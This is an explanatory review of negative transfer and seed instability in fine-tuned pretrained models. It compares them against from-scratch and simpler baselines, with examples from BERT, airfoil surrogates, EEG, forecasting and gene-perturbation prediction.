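# When pretraining hurts: negative transfer and instability in pretrained transformers under distribution shift

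## What is negative transfer, and against what is it measured?

Negative transfer occurs when earlier training on one body of data makes a machine-learning model worse at a task on another. The term comes from transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned from plentiful data where data are scarce. Most language systems now work this way. Developers first pretrain a large neural network on a great deal of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples of one task, such as sorting customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

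Pretraining usually helps. But when the pretraining data differ enough from the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned network can do worse than the same network trained without pretraining, do worse than a much simpler program, or do well on one run and poorly on the next. These are different findings, and each needs its own comparison.

### BERT and masked language modelling

Much of the early evidence concerns BERT, a network that Google researchers released in October 2018. BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers that each recompute the vector for every word in a passage using information from the other words. The smaller version has 110 million weights, or adjustable numbers, and the larger has 340 million.

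Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on English Wikipedia (2,500 million words) and a corpus of books (800 million words). The main task was masked language modelling, in which 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) are picked at random and the network predicts the originals from the text on both sides. Of the picked tokens, 80% are replaced with a blank marker, 10% are replaced with a random token and 10% stay the same. The last two cases are meant to reduce the mismatch with fine-tuning, where the blank marker never appears. In a second task, the network predicted whether one sentence followed another in the source document. Neither task needs human labels.

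Fine-tuning BERT means replacing the output layer that predicted words with a new, randomly initialized one, then continuing to train the whole network on labelled examples. For a two-class task, the new layer of the smaller BERT has only 1,536 weights, so nearly all of the classifier's weights start from their pretrained values. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the larger BERT scored 80.5, against 72.8 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT.

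### Three bodies of data, two shifts

Suppose a shop wants to use BERT to classify kettle reviews but has labels only for book reviews. The pretraining corpus is the encyclopedia articles and novels BERT was first trained on, the source data are the labelled book reviews, and the target data are the kettle reviews. The pretraining-target shift is the difference between the pretraining corpus and the kettle reviews, and the source-target shift is the difference between the book reviews and the kettle reviews. Papers use "domain shift" for both.

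If the shop pays someone to label a few hundred kettle reviews, it can fine-tune on those instead of the source data, leaving only the shift between pretraining and target data. *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models* (Guo and Yu, 2022) treats the two settings separately for this reason. The remedies also differ. Continuing pretraining on unlabelled kettle reviews addresses the shift from Wikipedia, while domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network to represent source and target text alike, addresses the shift from book reviews to kettle reviews.

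*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) distinguishes three simple kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same. The paper's example is a survey on overcrowding that samples only people on a city's main square. In prior shift, the proportions of the labels change, as when a new maintenance policy makes machine faults rarer. In concept shift, the right label for the same input changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara (*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, 2022).

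That review uses "label shift" for a change in what the labels mean, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which surveys roughly the same area, uses it for a change in the labels' proportions. The terms "concept shift" and "prior shift" avoid the ambiguity.

The distinction has practical weight because it settles what a developer can repair without target labels. Write $h$ for a classifier, $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong answer, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ for the source and target distributions. The classifier's expected error on the target equals an average over source examples, provided each one carries a weight:

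$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\left[\ell(h(x),y)\,\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}\right]$$

Under covariate shift the fraction reduces to $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which one can estimate from unlabelled target text. Under prior shift it reduces to $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, so the target's label proportions suffice. Under concept shift it reduces to $p_T(y\mid x)/p_S(y\mid x)$, and estimating that requires labelled target examples. Real domain changes mix all three. Between book reviews and kettle reviews, the vocabulary changes, the share of negative reviews changes, and "predictable" turns from a criticism into a compliment.

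Reweighting also fails when the source has no examples resembling the target, because there is nothing to upweight. Pretraining can help in that case. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) reports that pretraining makes models more robust when they must extrapolate beyond the fine-tuning data, but does not fix failures caused by biases in that data.

These names fit the source-target shift better than the pretraining-target shift. In masked language modelling the label is the hidden word, and in review classification it is a verdict, so the label set changes between the two stages. By "pretraining-target shift", people mostly mean that the text is different.

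### A difference between two training procedures

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the study of negative transfer in machine learning to a short workshop paper, *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues, 2005). Rosenstein and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, using 3,966 labelled invitations from 21 people, eight from a military exercise and 13 from an academic setting. They took one person as the target, trained on between 2 and 32 of that person's examples, and added all the data from someone else. Their algorithm fitted a simple probabilistic classifier to each of the two people while pulling the two sets of parameters towards each other.

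Data from another person helped if the two people were similar and hurt if they were not, and both effects faded as the target person's own examples accumulated. The paper is also an early example of why the choice of baseline matters. The algorithm almost always did at least as well as a cruder method that pooled everyone's data, but for many pairs of people it did worse than a classifier that used only the target person's data.

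Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the idea into a formula. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $S$ the source data and $T$ the target data. The negative transfer gap is

$$R_T(A(S,T)) - R_T(A(\varnothing,T))$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no source data. Negative transfer is a gap above zero: the algorithm makes more errors on the target with the source data than without them.

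Wang and colleagues justify using the same $A$ on both sides by ruling out two alternatives. The first is to compare the best possible algorithm that has the source data with the best possible algorithm that lacks them. This comparison could never show negative transfer, because an algorithm with the source data is free to ignore them. The second is to compare a particular algorithm with the best possible one that uses only target data. A mediocre algorithm that ignored the source data would then count as a case of negative transfer, even though no transfer took place.

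Their experiments show that whether source data helps or hurts depends on how much labelled target data is available. In one, a domain-adversarial method was transferred from amazon.com product pictures to photographs taken with an SLR camera, across 31 categories. With no labelled target images, the source data raised accuracy by 73.7 points. The gain fell to 28.4 points with labels on 10% of the target training images and 1.5 points with labels on 30%. With labels on half of them, the source data lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Source, target and algorithm were the same throughout, but with more target labels the source data had less to add and could do just as much harm.

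The 73.7 is less impressive than it looks because the control had no labels to learn from and scored about 2.5%, roughly what blind guessing among 31 categories yields. Zhang and colleagues go further and say that nobody can compute the gap when the target has no labels. Either way, the comparison is uninformative for unsupervised domain adaptation, where the source is labelled and the target is not. The control there should be the same model fine-tuned on the source data without any target data.

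Wang and colleagues also started both sides of this comparison from a pretrained image network, so their results measure the effect of the source data and don't show whether pretraining helped. To measure the effect of pretraining, let $S$ be the pretraining corpus, $A(S,T)$ the pretrained network after fine-tuning, and $A(\varnothing,T)$ the same architecture trained on the task data from random weights. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification*, use "negative transfer" in this sense, for a pretrained model that does worse than one trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch needs its own tuning, so "the same algorithm" cannot mean identical settings. The small learning rates and three passes over the data that suit a pretrained BERT would leave a randomly initialised one barely trained, making pretraining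 look better than it is.

Other papers measure negative transfer differently. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026), which studies small language models that do mathematics, uses the term for a loss of performance after fine-tuning, often to below the model's score before any fine-tuning. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) uses well-tuned ridge regression, a simple linear method, as its baseline. Both comparisons are sensible, but a paper that reports negative transfer using one may report none using another.

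| Control | How it differs from the fine-tuned model | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same network from scratch | Starts from random weights | Whether pretraining helped |
| Frozen features (linear probing) | Pretrained weights stay fixed; only a new output layer trains | Whether changing the pretrained weights helped |
| Pretrained model with no fine-tuning | Sees no task examples in training | Whether fine-tuning helped |
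| Source-only baseline | Makes no use of target data | Whether adapting to the target helped |
| Simpler model | Another method altogether, often without pretraining | Whether the transformer was worth using |

In an invented example, two of the rows lead to different conclusions. A pretrained transformer classifies 84% of target reviews correctly, and the same transformer trained from scratch classifies 80% correctly. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in each review and ignores their order, gets 86%. Pretraining cut the transformer's error from 20% to 16%, so the gap is minus 4 points and the transfer was positive. The bag-of-words classifier is still 2 points more accurate, and the shop should probably use it. But pretraining did not cause the transformer's deficit, which would have been 6 points without it.

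If the scores were instead 84% for the pretrained model, 87% for the model trained from scratch and 80% for bag-of-words, both conclusions would reverse. The pretrained model would show negative transfer even though it comfortably beat bag-of-words. A paper that ran only the bag-of-words control would report a success.

### Spread across seeds

All of this assumes that each training procedure has one score. In practice, the score depends on random choices made during training, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. When fine-tuning BERT, the seed determines the new output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Instability is the spread in final scores across training runs that differ only in their seed.

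Devlin and colleagues found the larger BERT "sometimes unstable on small datasets", so they ran several restarts and kept the one that did best on validation data. This is a reasonable way to get a good model, but it works poorly for comparing two procedures because the best of several runs hides the spread and favors whichever procedure had more attempts.

The spread across random seeds depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, for large language models, the variance in accuracy over five seeds was 0.07 on QQP, which tests whether two questions are duplicates, and 18.22 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another. The standard deviations are about 0.3 and 4.3 points. QQP has about 363,000 training examples and RTE about 2,500.

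Pretraining can improve both accuracy and stability. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a small image network on 30 target images, with eight seeds for each method. Training from scratch gives an average accuracy of 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Frozen pretrained features average 69.5% with a deviation of 1.0, and full fine-tuning averages 76.7% with a deviation of 1.2. A single lucky run from scratch could still have beaten the frozen features.

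In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek and saw no gain in accuracy. They blamed the training corpus and built five more before measuring how much results varied between seeds. When they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, they got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was wider than every effect they had been interpreting. The error bar that papers usually quote reflects the limited number of test questions. It was 3.4 points either way on their benchmark and did not include variation between seeds. Two runs nearly matched and one scored much lower, which may mean that training occasionally fails rather than varying evenly, but three runs are too few to tell.

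They also worked out how many runs a trustworthy comparison would take. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two procedures whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, at the 5% significance level and with a 90% chance of success, each procedure needs about

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points that came to 11 runs per procedure for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for one of 3.2. They could afford neither. The 4-point benefit of pretraining in the invented example would need 26 runs a side at that level of noise. If the standard deviation were 1 point the formula would ask for two, and a careful experimenter would do more, because two runs are not enough to find out what the standard deviation is.

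## When does a fine-tuned transformer lose to the same model trained from scratch?

A pretrained transformer rarely loses clearly to the same model trained from scratch if fine-tuning can update all its weights. Ties are common, and losses become more likely when most of the pretrained weights stay fixed or task data are plentiful. Much of the evidence comes from outside language processing. Some comes from convolutional networks, which have no attention, so that part applies to transformers only by analogy.

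### Leaving most of the network fixed

Simulating the airflow around a wing takes a lot of computing, so engineers train neural networks to predict the result. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained a convolutional network on 254,909 simulations of one family of airfoils (wing cross-sections). They then fine-tuned it on a second family, shaped to keep the airflow smooth over much of the surface. Before fine-tuning, the network's average error in predicting lift on the new family was 88% of the average lift, only slightly better than always predicting zero lift.

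The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1,000 simulations of the new family in several ways, which differed in which weights could change. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights on the same simulations. They gave it 300 passes over the data, compared with 150 for the fine-tuned versions, because it learned more slowly. They repeated these experiments on a harder target, which combined the new shapes with a more detailed physical model of where the airflow turns turbulent.

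| What trains | Share of weights | Lift error, new shapes | Lift error, new shapes and physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.4951 | 0.3300 |
| Normalisation layers and head | 0.05% | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
| Everything, from random weights | 100% | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |
| New adapter beside the fixed network | 5% added | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Second half of the network (decoder) | 35% | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
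| Everything, from pretrained weights | 100% | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |

Full fine-tuning cut the error by about a quarter compared with training from scratch. Updating only the output head and the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, gave no benefit over scratch. When the researchers spread the 1,000 simulations over many more airfoils, this light fine-tuning was worse than scratch on both targets. They ran each strategy on a single draw of the training data, and errors for the same setup moved by up to 6% when they averaged over more draws, so the 5% deficit in the new-shapes column could be chance.

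A pretrained model can beat training from scratch even when its original weights stay fixed. Adding an adapter, a small set of new layers that runs alongside the existing ones, achieved 83% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over scratch. The same adapter on a network frozen at random weights had an error of 0.1117, twice that of training from scratch. The pretrained features were useful, but only to layers that could recombine them, and rescaling them was not enough.

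Vision transformers, which process patches of an image much like words, can lose by a wider margin. In each layer, attention mixes information between patches, and a small network called an MLP then processes each patch separately. Earlier researchers reported that a fresh transformer could recover the full benefit of pretraining from a pretrained model's attention patterns alone. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested this on 20 pretrained models from 11 families. They either copied the attention weights into a fresh network and froze them, or trained the fresh network to imitate the pretrained model's attention patterns. The rest of the network started from random weights and learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

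With attention from seven of the families, the fresh network beat training from scratch by up to 13.9 points. With attention from the other four (DINOv2, a variant of DINOv2, CLIP and BEiTv2), it did worse than training from scratch under both methods, by up to 5.1 points. When training with the imitation method was extended from 20 passes over the data to 100, the fresh network still trailed throughout with attention from the small models of both DINOv2 families.

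Qin and colleagues trace these losses to architecture, so the losses are not evidence about distribution shift. The four families contain components, such as extra scaling layers, that the fresh network lacked. Adding the missing components with random weights turned all four losses into gains. Ordinary fine-tuning helped even without the missing components. Loading the small DINOv2 model's weights into the standard network and training everything raised accuracy to 71.0%, from 65.3% with random starting weights. Loading only the MLP weights gave 69.2%, and loading only the attention weights gave 63.7%, which is worse than starting from random weights.

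### What a large fine-tuning set does to the value of pretraining

Pochinapeddi and colleagues measure the benefit of pretraining as the ratio $N'/N$, where $N$ is the number of task examples used to fine-tune the pretrained network and $N'$ is the number a network trained from scratch needs to reach the same error. On the new airfoil shapes, the ratio was 3.3 at 1,000 examples and 1.4 at 10,000. With all 36,412 training simulations, the two networks were effectively tied, with errors of 0.0262 for the pretrained network and 0.0266 for the one trained from scratch.

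Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, ran a similar comparison on language models with far more task data. They fine-tuned four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 architecture, each on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions to either mathematics or programming problems. That is about 30 times the number of words in BERT's pretraining corpus. Each model started from random weights, weights pretrained very briefly on 10 billion tokens of general text, or the released weights, pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved a problem on a recent edition of LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming.

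| Model size (weights) | From scratch | Very short pretraining | Full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| 3 billion | 40.4 | 39.6 | 53.7 |
| 7 billion | 42.9 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| 14 billion | 48.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the pretrained 7-billion-weight model solved 12.6%, so most of its final score came with fine-tuning. A randomly initialised model reached three quarters of that score without pretraining. The very short pretraining run used less than a thousandth of the full token count and closed a little over half of the remaining gap. Because that run included no text chosen for programming, Hassid and colleagues infer that pretraining helps here largely by providing a better starting point for optimisation.

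At the smallest size, the model with short pretraining scored lower than the one trained from scratch, by 3.4 points on programming and 4 points on a standard set of mathematics problems (70.4% against 74.4%). This is negative transfer in the strict sense. It came from too little pretraining, and full pretraining removed it.

Fully pretrained models scored 9 to 14 points higher on this test at every size. The setting also favoured the models trained from scratch, because competition mathematics and programming require little knowledge of the world, and fine-tuning sets of this kind often consist of text written by pretrained models. Models fine-tuned on mathematics did poorly at programming and vice versa, whether or not they had been pretrained.

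A model trained from scratch can also overtake a fine-tuned one when the fine-tuning set is large. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) compared pretrained and randomly initialised models at predicting the properties of molecules, across a range of dataset sizes. Performance followed a power law in both cases. The pretrained models started higher but gained less from each increase in data, and on one dataset, PCBA, the randomly initialised models overtook them at about 40,000 examples.

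If the score grows roughly as $aN^b$, pretraining raises $a$ and lowers $b$, and the curves meet at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{a_{\text{pre}}}{a_{\text{scratch}}}\right)^{1/(b_{\text{scratch}}-b_{\text{pre}})}$$

The point where the curves cross is very sensitive to the difference between their exponents. With a hypothetical head start of 10%, the curves cross at about 14,000 examples if the exponents differ by 0.01, and at about 190 million if they differ by 0.005. One group can therefore observe a crossover while another, with a similar model and a slightly different task, never has nearly enough data to reach one.

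*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) had already reported small fine-tuned models that never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times a reference amount of data that depends on model size. Both papers suggest that pretrained weights can "ossify", or become less able to adapt, which is one of several proposed explanations for why pretraining can hurt.

### Training the control for long enough

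*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) is the classic demonstration that a from-scratch baseline needs a longer training schedule than fine-tuning. He, Girshick and Dollár trained convolutional networks to draw boxes around objects in photographs, using the roughly 118,000 training images in COCO. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for pretrained networks, changed how the networks normalise their signals so that they could train from scratch, and varied the number of training steps.

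After 180,000 steps, the normal schedule for fine-tuning, the pretrained network had an average precision of 40.3 (out of 100) and the one trained from scratch had 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3, so the 3.5-point advantage from pretraining had disappeared. Larger networks showed the same pattern, with differences of about half a point in favour of training from scratch.

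The researchers then reduced the number of training images. They retuned the settings for the pretrained network and used the same settings for the network trained from scratch, which favored the pretrained network.

| Training images | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

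With 10,000 images, the network trained from scratch took 220,000 steps to match what the pretrained one reached in 60,000. With 1,000 images, more steps did not help. The network trained from scratch fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one did but failed on new images, and tuning its settings separately raised its score only to 5.4.

The number of images is a crude measure of how much a model can learn from a dataset. He and colleagues had 15,000 training images from PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, yet the network trained from scratch stalled at 77.6, while the pretrained one reached 82.7. They suspect that VOC behaves like a smaller dataset because its images contain about two labelled objects each, against seven in COCO, and cover 20 categories instead of 80.

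Language models show a similar lag. In Hassid and colleagues' experiments, models without full pretraining were weak for the first few thousand of 50,000 steps, then improved rapidly until about step 20,000.

### When task data are scarce

Training from scratch can fail almost completely when there is little task data. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares speech recognisers fine-tuned on 82 hours of recordings in a low-resource language with the same architectures trained from random weights. The models trained from scratch scored 60 to 77 points worse. Even after eight passes over the data, the from-scratch Parakeet model got stuck repeating itself on 1,145 of the 1,250 test clips. The controls used an untuned learning rate, and the paper acknowledges that a better training recipe would narrow the gap. But most of the gap would probably remain, because 82 hours is very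 little data for learning speech recognition from scratch.

Medical imaging has some of the broadest evidence in favour of pretraining. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a convolutional network and a transformer on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans and tested them on 108 tasks. With only 10 labelled scans per task, the pretrained convolutional network outlined organs and lesions better than the same network trained from scratch, by an average of 3 Dice points over six datasets. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale of 0 to 100. The pretrained transformer classified scans better than the same transformer trained from scratch, by 8.3 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

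The gains from pretraining also held under distribution shift. In tests on a dataset from a different site or scanner than the fine-tuning data, the pretrained convolutional network scored 74.9 and the version trained from scratch scored 70.4.

The same study contains two warnings. No earlier 3D pretrained model beat nnU-Net, a system that adapts its layout to each dataset and trains from scratch. Results on pancreas scans show how this can happen even when pretraining helps:

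- A network with a fixed layout scored 56.5 from scratch and 61.8 with pretraining.
- A network with its layout fitted to the scans scored 63.7 from scratch and 67.0 with pretraining.

Pretraining added 3 to 5 points with either layout, but the pretrained network with the fixed layout still scored below the network with a fitted layout trained from scratch. In classification, pretraining lowered the convolutional network's scores below those of its from-scratch control, which Harsy and colleagues call negative transfer. They attribute it to a mismatch between the pretraining task, reconstructing hidden parts of a scan, and classification, which requires a judgement about the whole scan.

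Smaller studies also find the usual gains from pretraining. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a large convolutional network classified cell images with 91.35% accuracy when pretrained and 87.99% when trained from scratch. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations below 0.2 percentage points. A vision transformer also scored higher when pretrained.

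None of this proves that the large outside corpus is what helps. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the corpus separately from the effect of pretraining itself. They took ten text-classification datasets, from 27 megabytes to 1.4 gigabytes, and trained ELECTRA, a small relative of BERT with 14 million weights, in three ways. One version started from random weights and trained directly on the labeled examples. Another was pretrained on books and Wikipedia before fine-tuning. The third was pretrained on the text of the task's own training set, without labels, and then fine-tuned on the same examples with labels.

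The network trained from scratch on the labeled data scored worst on all ten datasets. Its gap to the version pretrained on books and Wikipedia was sometimes small, as in sorting news stories by topic (91.75% against 93.72%), and sometimes much larger. On PAWS, a test of whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, the network trained from scratch scored 50.00%, chance level for a two-way choice, while the pretrained one scored 97.30%. Even on the largest dataset, 1.4 gigabytes of Amazon reviews, the network trained from scratch trailed by 2.3 points.

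Pretraining on the task's own text beat pretraining on books and Wikipedia on seven of the ten datasets, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. Pretraining on books and Wikipedia was clearly better for judging whether one sentence implies another (82.29% against 78.39%) and for answering questions about a passage (75.96 against 63.01). When the experiment was repeated with RoBERTa, a larger model, pretraining on the task's own text won on five of the ten datasets.

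A network can therefore beat its from-scratch control by a wide margin without learning anything from outside the task. This affects how to interpret the comparison under distribution shift, because a pretrained model that beats the from-scratch model by 5 points may get all 5 from the pretraining procedure and none from the corpus. A model pretrained on the task's own text is a stricter control, and the standard pretrained model scored slightly lower than this control on most of these datasets.

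*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) suggests that transformers trained on labels alone may do so badly because their attention layers learn little from the labels. Freezing those layers at random weights and training the rest of the network from scratch barely changed performance, except on Pathfinder, a task about tracing lines in an image. A short pretraining, on the task data or on different data, improved the fit to the training labels and sometimes the accuracy on new examples.

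### How often full fine-tuning clearly loses

Counting how often fine-tuning loses requires many comparisons under one protocol, with enough seeds to tell a loss from noise. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained models for EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) on five datasets. They compared each with the same architecture trained from random weights, using five seeds, and called a difference clear if it was more than twice its standard deviation across seeds.

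Pretraining gave a positive average gain in 23 of the 30 pairs, but the gain was clear in only five. There was one clear loss, and the other 24 pairs fell within the noise. One pair had a loss of 0.060 on a single seed but an average gain of 0.059 over five seeds, so a researcher who ran it once could have reported negative transfer.

The clear loss was by LUNA, a model fine-tuned to recognise Alzheimer's disease. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.290 lower than that of its randomly initialised version. The pretrained models had used a lower learning rate than the randomly initialised ones, which might have explained the gap. But when both versions of LUNA were rerun at three shared learning rates, the pretrained one still lost by 0.184, 0.287 and 0.124.

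LUNA's pretrained features did no worse than random ones when the researchers kept them fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, so the model fell behind only once fine-tuning changed its weights. This happened even though the dataset was tiny, which usually favours pretraining. The training set had 347 five-second recordings, and the test set had four people.

Full fine-tuning seldom loses to training from scratch, and forecasting is the main exception. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) pretrained an eight-layer transformer on about 680,000 series from a public forecasting archive, using seven pretraining methods, then fully fine-tuned it on new datasets with five seeds. The pretrained model had lower squared error than the same model trained from scratch in only 3 of 35 forecasting comparisons. Pretraining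 won 42 of 63 comparisons in classification, and between 60% and 69% of those in anomaly detection, depending on the measure.

These counts include differences of any size, so the 32 forecasting comparisons that pretraining failed to win are not all clear losses in Jeon and colleagues' sense. They also aren't independent, because the seven methods share one control on each dataset. Still, the direction is too consistent to dismiss as noise, so a developer of forecasting models should train the from-scratch control.

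*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) tested models on predicting the next step in a business process from the steps so far. Fine-tuned GPT-2 models did better on some datasets and networks of the same size trained from scratch did better on others, with no consistent pattern.

Distance from the pretraining corpus does not seem to decide the outcome by itself, although business records and weather readings do look very different from the text or mixed archives used for pretraining. The speech recognisers had trained on other languages and still gained at least 60 points. In their airfoil experiments, Pochinapeddi and colleagues compared a nearer target with a farther one that changed the physics as well as the shapes. Pretraining helped less on the farther target with 1,000 examples (a gain of 2.6 against 3.3) but more with 10,000 (1.7 against 1.4). Distance reduced the initial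 benefit but made it last longer, probably because the farther target was also harder to learn from scratch.

Training from scratch matched fine-tuning at 10,000 images in object detection, about 36,000 simulations for airfoils and about 40,000 molecules on PCBA. The object detectors trained from scratch needed at least three times as many training steps as the pretrained ones. Text transformers trained from scratch did not match fine-tuned ones with any comparable amount of data, and they still scored 9 to 14 points lower after training on 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. Freezing most of the pretrained weights can eliminate the advantage of pretraining with far less task data, as it did with 1,000 airfoil simulations.

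When a model trained from scratch catches up with a fully fine-tuned one, the two usually tie. The fine-tuned model clearly loses in one EEG pair out of 30, in the small molecule and language models with large task datasets, and in the medical network whose pretraining suited a different kind of task. Small losses may be routine in forecasting. On text classification, the task closest to sorting a shop's reviews, Krishna and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did not lose to plain training from scratch on any of ten datasets, with either architecture.

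## When does a simpler model beat a fine-tuned transformer?

Simpler models most often beat fine-tuned transformers when the simpler model's assumptions fit the data, for example when an effect is the sum of its parts, or when the test data come from a setting the transformer was not trained on. There are examples in text classification, biology, forecasting and audio. Few of them show that pretraining did harm, because few of the studies included the same transformer trained from random weights.

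With $R$ for the error on the target data, a pretrained transformer's deficit against a simple model splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{pretrained}} - R_{\text{simple}} = (R_{\text{pretrained}} - R_{\text{scratch}}) + (R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{simple}})$$

The performance gap between a fine-tuned transformer and a simpler model has two parts. The first is negative transfer, the performance lost by pretraining the transformer instead of training it from scratch. The second is the performance lost by using a transformer at all, which grows when the network is too large for the amount of labeled data, when the tuning is poor, or when simple features already carry the signal. A study without a from-scratch control measures only the total.

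### Word counts

In 2022 Wahba, Madhavji and Steinbacher compared four pretrained language models with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary separating two classes by the widest margin. The SVM's only input was word counts, weighted so that words found in most documents counted for less. The fine-tuned language models did not significantly outperform the SVM on three public datasets or on one real-world collection full of specialist vocabulary.

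When a fine-tuned transformer only ties with an SVM, that is weak evidence against pretraining. Pretraining helped on all ten text datasets that Krishna and colleagues tested, though only a little in classifying news stories by topic. A story's vocabulary is nearly enough to identify its topic, so a method that only counts words loses little accuracy. Word counts would presumably fail on PAWS, where the two sentences in a pair share most of their words.

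### Adding up the effects of genes

Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell, and several groups have pretrained transformers on these measurements from tens of millions of cells. Two of these models, scGPT and Geneformer, learn much as BERT does, by predicting hidden parts of the input. Researchers hope to use such models to predict how a cell responds when they turn particular genes up or down.

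Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five pretrained models and two other deep networks on this task. Their data came from cancer cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single-gene experiments and half of the pairs, and the other 62 pairs served as the test, with five random splits. The baseline added the two separate effects:

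$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{\varnothing}$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the average gene activities after turning up gene A or gene B alone, and $y_{\varnothing}$ is the activity in untreated cells. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum, which uses no data on gene pairs.

Only about 4% of the responses (5,035 of 124,000) clearly differed from the sum. The sum cannot predict these exceptions by construction, so the deep models could have improved on it there, but none identified them better than a baseline that predicted no change. For genes not perturbed in the training data, no deep model consistently beat a linear model or the average of the training responses.

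Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested what pretraining had contributed by giving the linear model the gene embeddings (lists of numbers describing each gene) from scGPT and another model, scFoundation. The linear model then beat the plain average, but it did not consistently beat the same model with embeddings computed from the training data. Pretraining on general collections of cells gave only a small benefit over random embeddings. The linear model consistently beat every other method when it used embeddings computed from perturbation experiments in a different cell line.

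So pretraining did no visible harm here, but the general corpus taught the models little about perturbations. The shift was also large, because the benchmark used only cancer cell lines, while Geneformer and the main version of scGPT had trained on cells without cancer. *Systema* also reports that simple averages performed comparably to three established deep models on ten datasets, and *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models.

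### The defenders' replies

Some defenders of the deep models blame the way they are scored. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* covers 14 datasets and 13 measures of accuracy, and concludes that common measures, including mean squared error, often fail to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. On better-calibrated measures, the deep models beat the average and linear baselines, and in some cases even the additive one.

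*Diversity by Design* (2025) describes a flaw in how these models are often scored, which is by correlating the predicted change from untreated cells with the measured change. If the untreated cells differ systematically from all the treated ones, every measured change contains the same offset, and a model that always predicts the average change can score well without any information about the perturbed gene. The paper also argues that the real response is so diluted in these data that models trained on squared error tend to predict the average. These problems weaken the case for the baselines, but predicting the average is also a real failure of the deep models, whose predictions for most genes barely changed from one perturbation to the next in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests.

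Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, evaluated more than 600 models and found an advantage for some pretrained embeddings even with ordinary distance measures. They work at GenBio AI, which develops some of the models they tested. On the gene-pair dataset, they also saw little benefit from pretrained embeddings. On a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some embeddings were no better than simple baselines and others were much better. In one cell line, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error.

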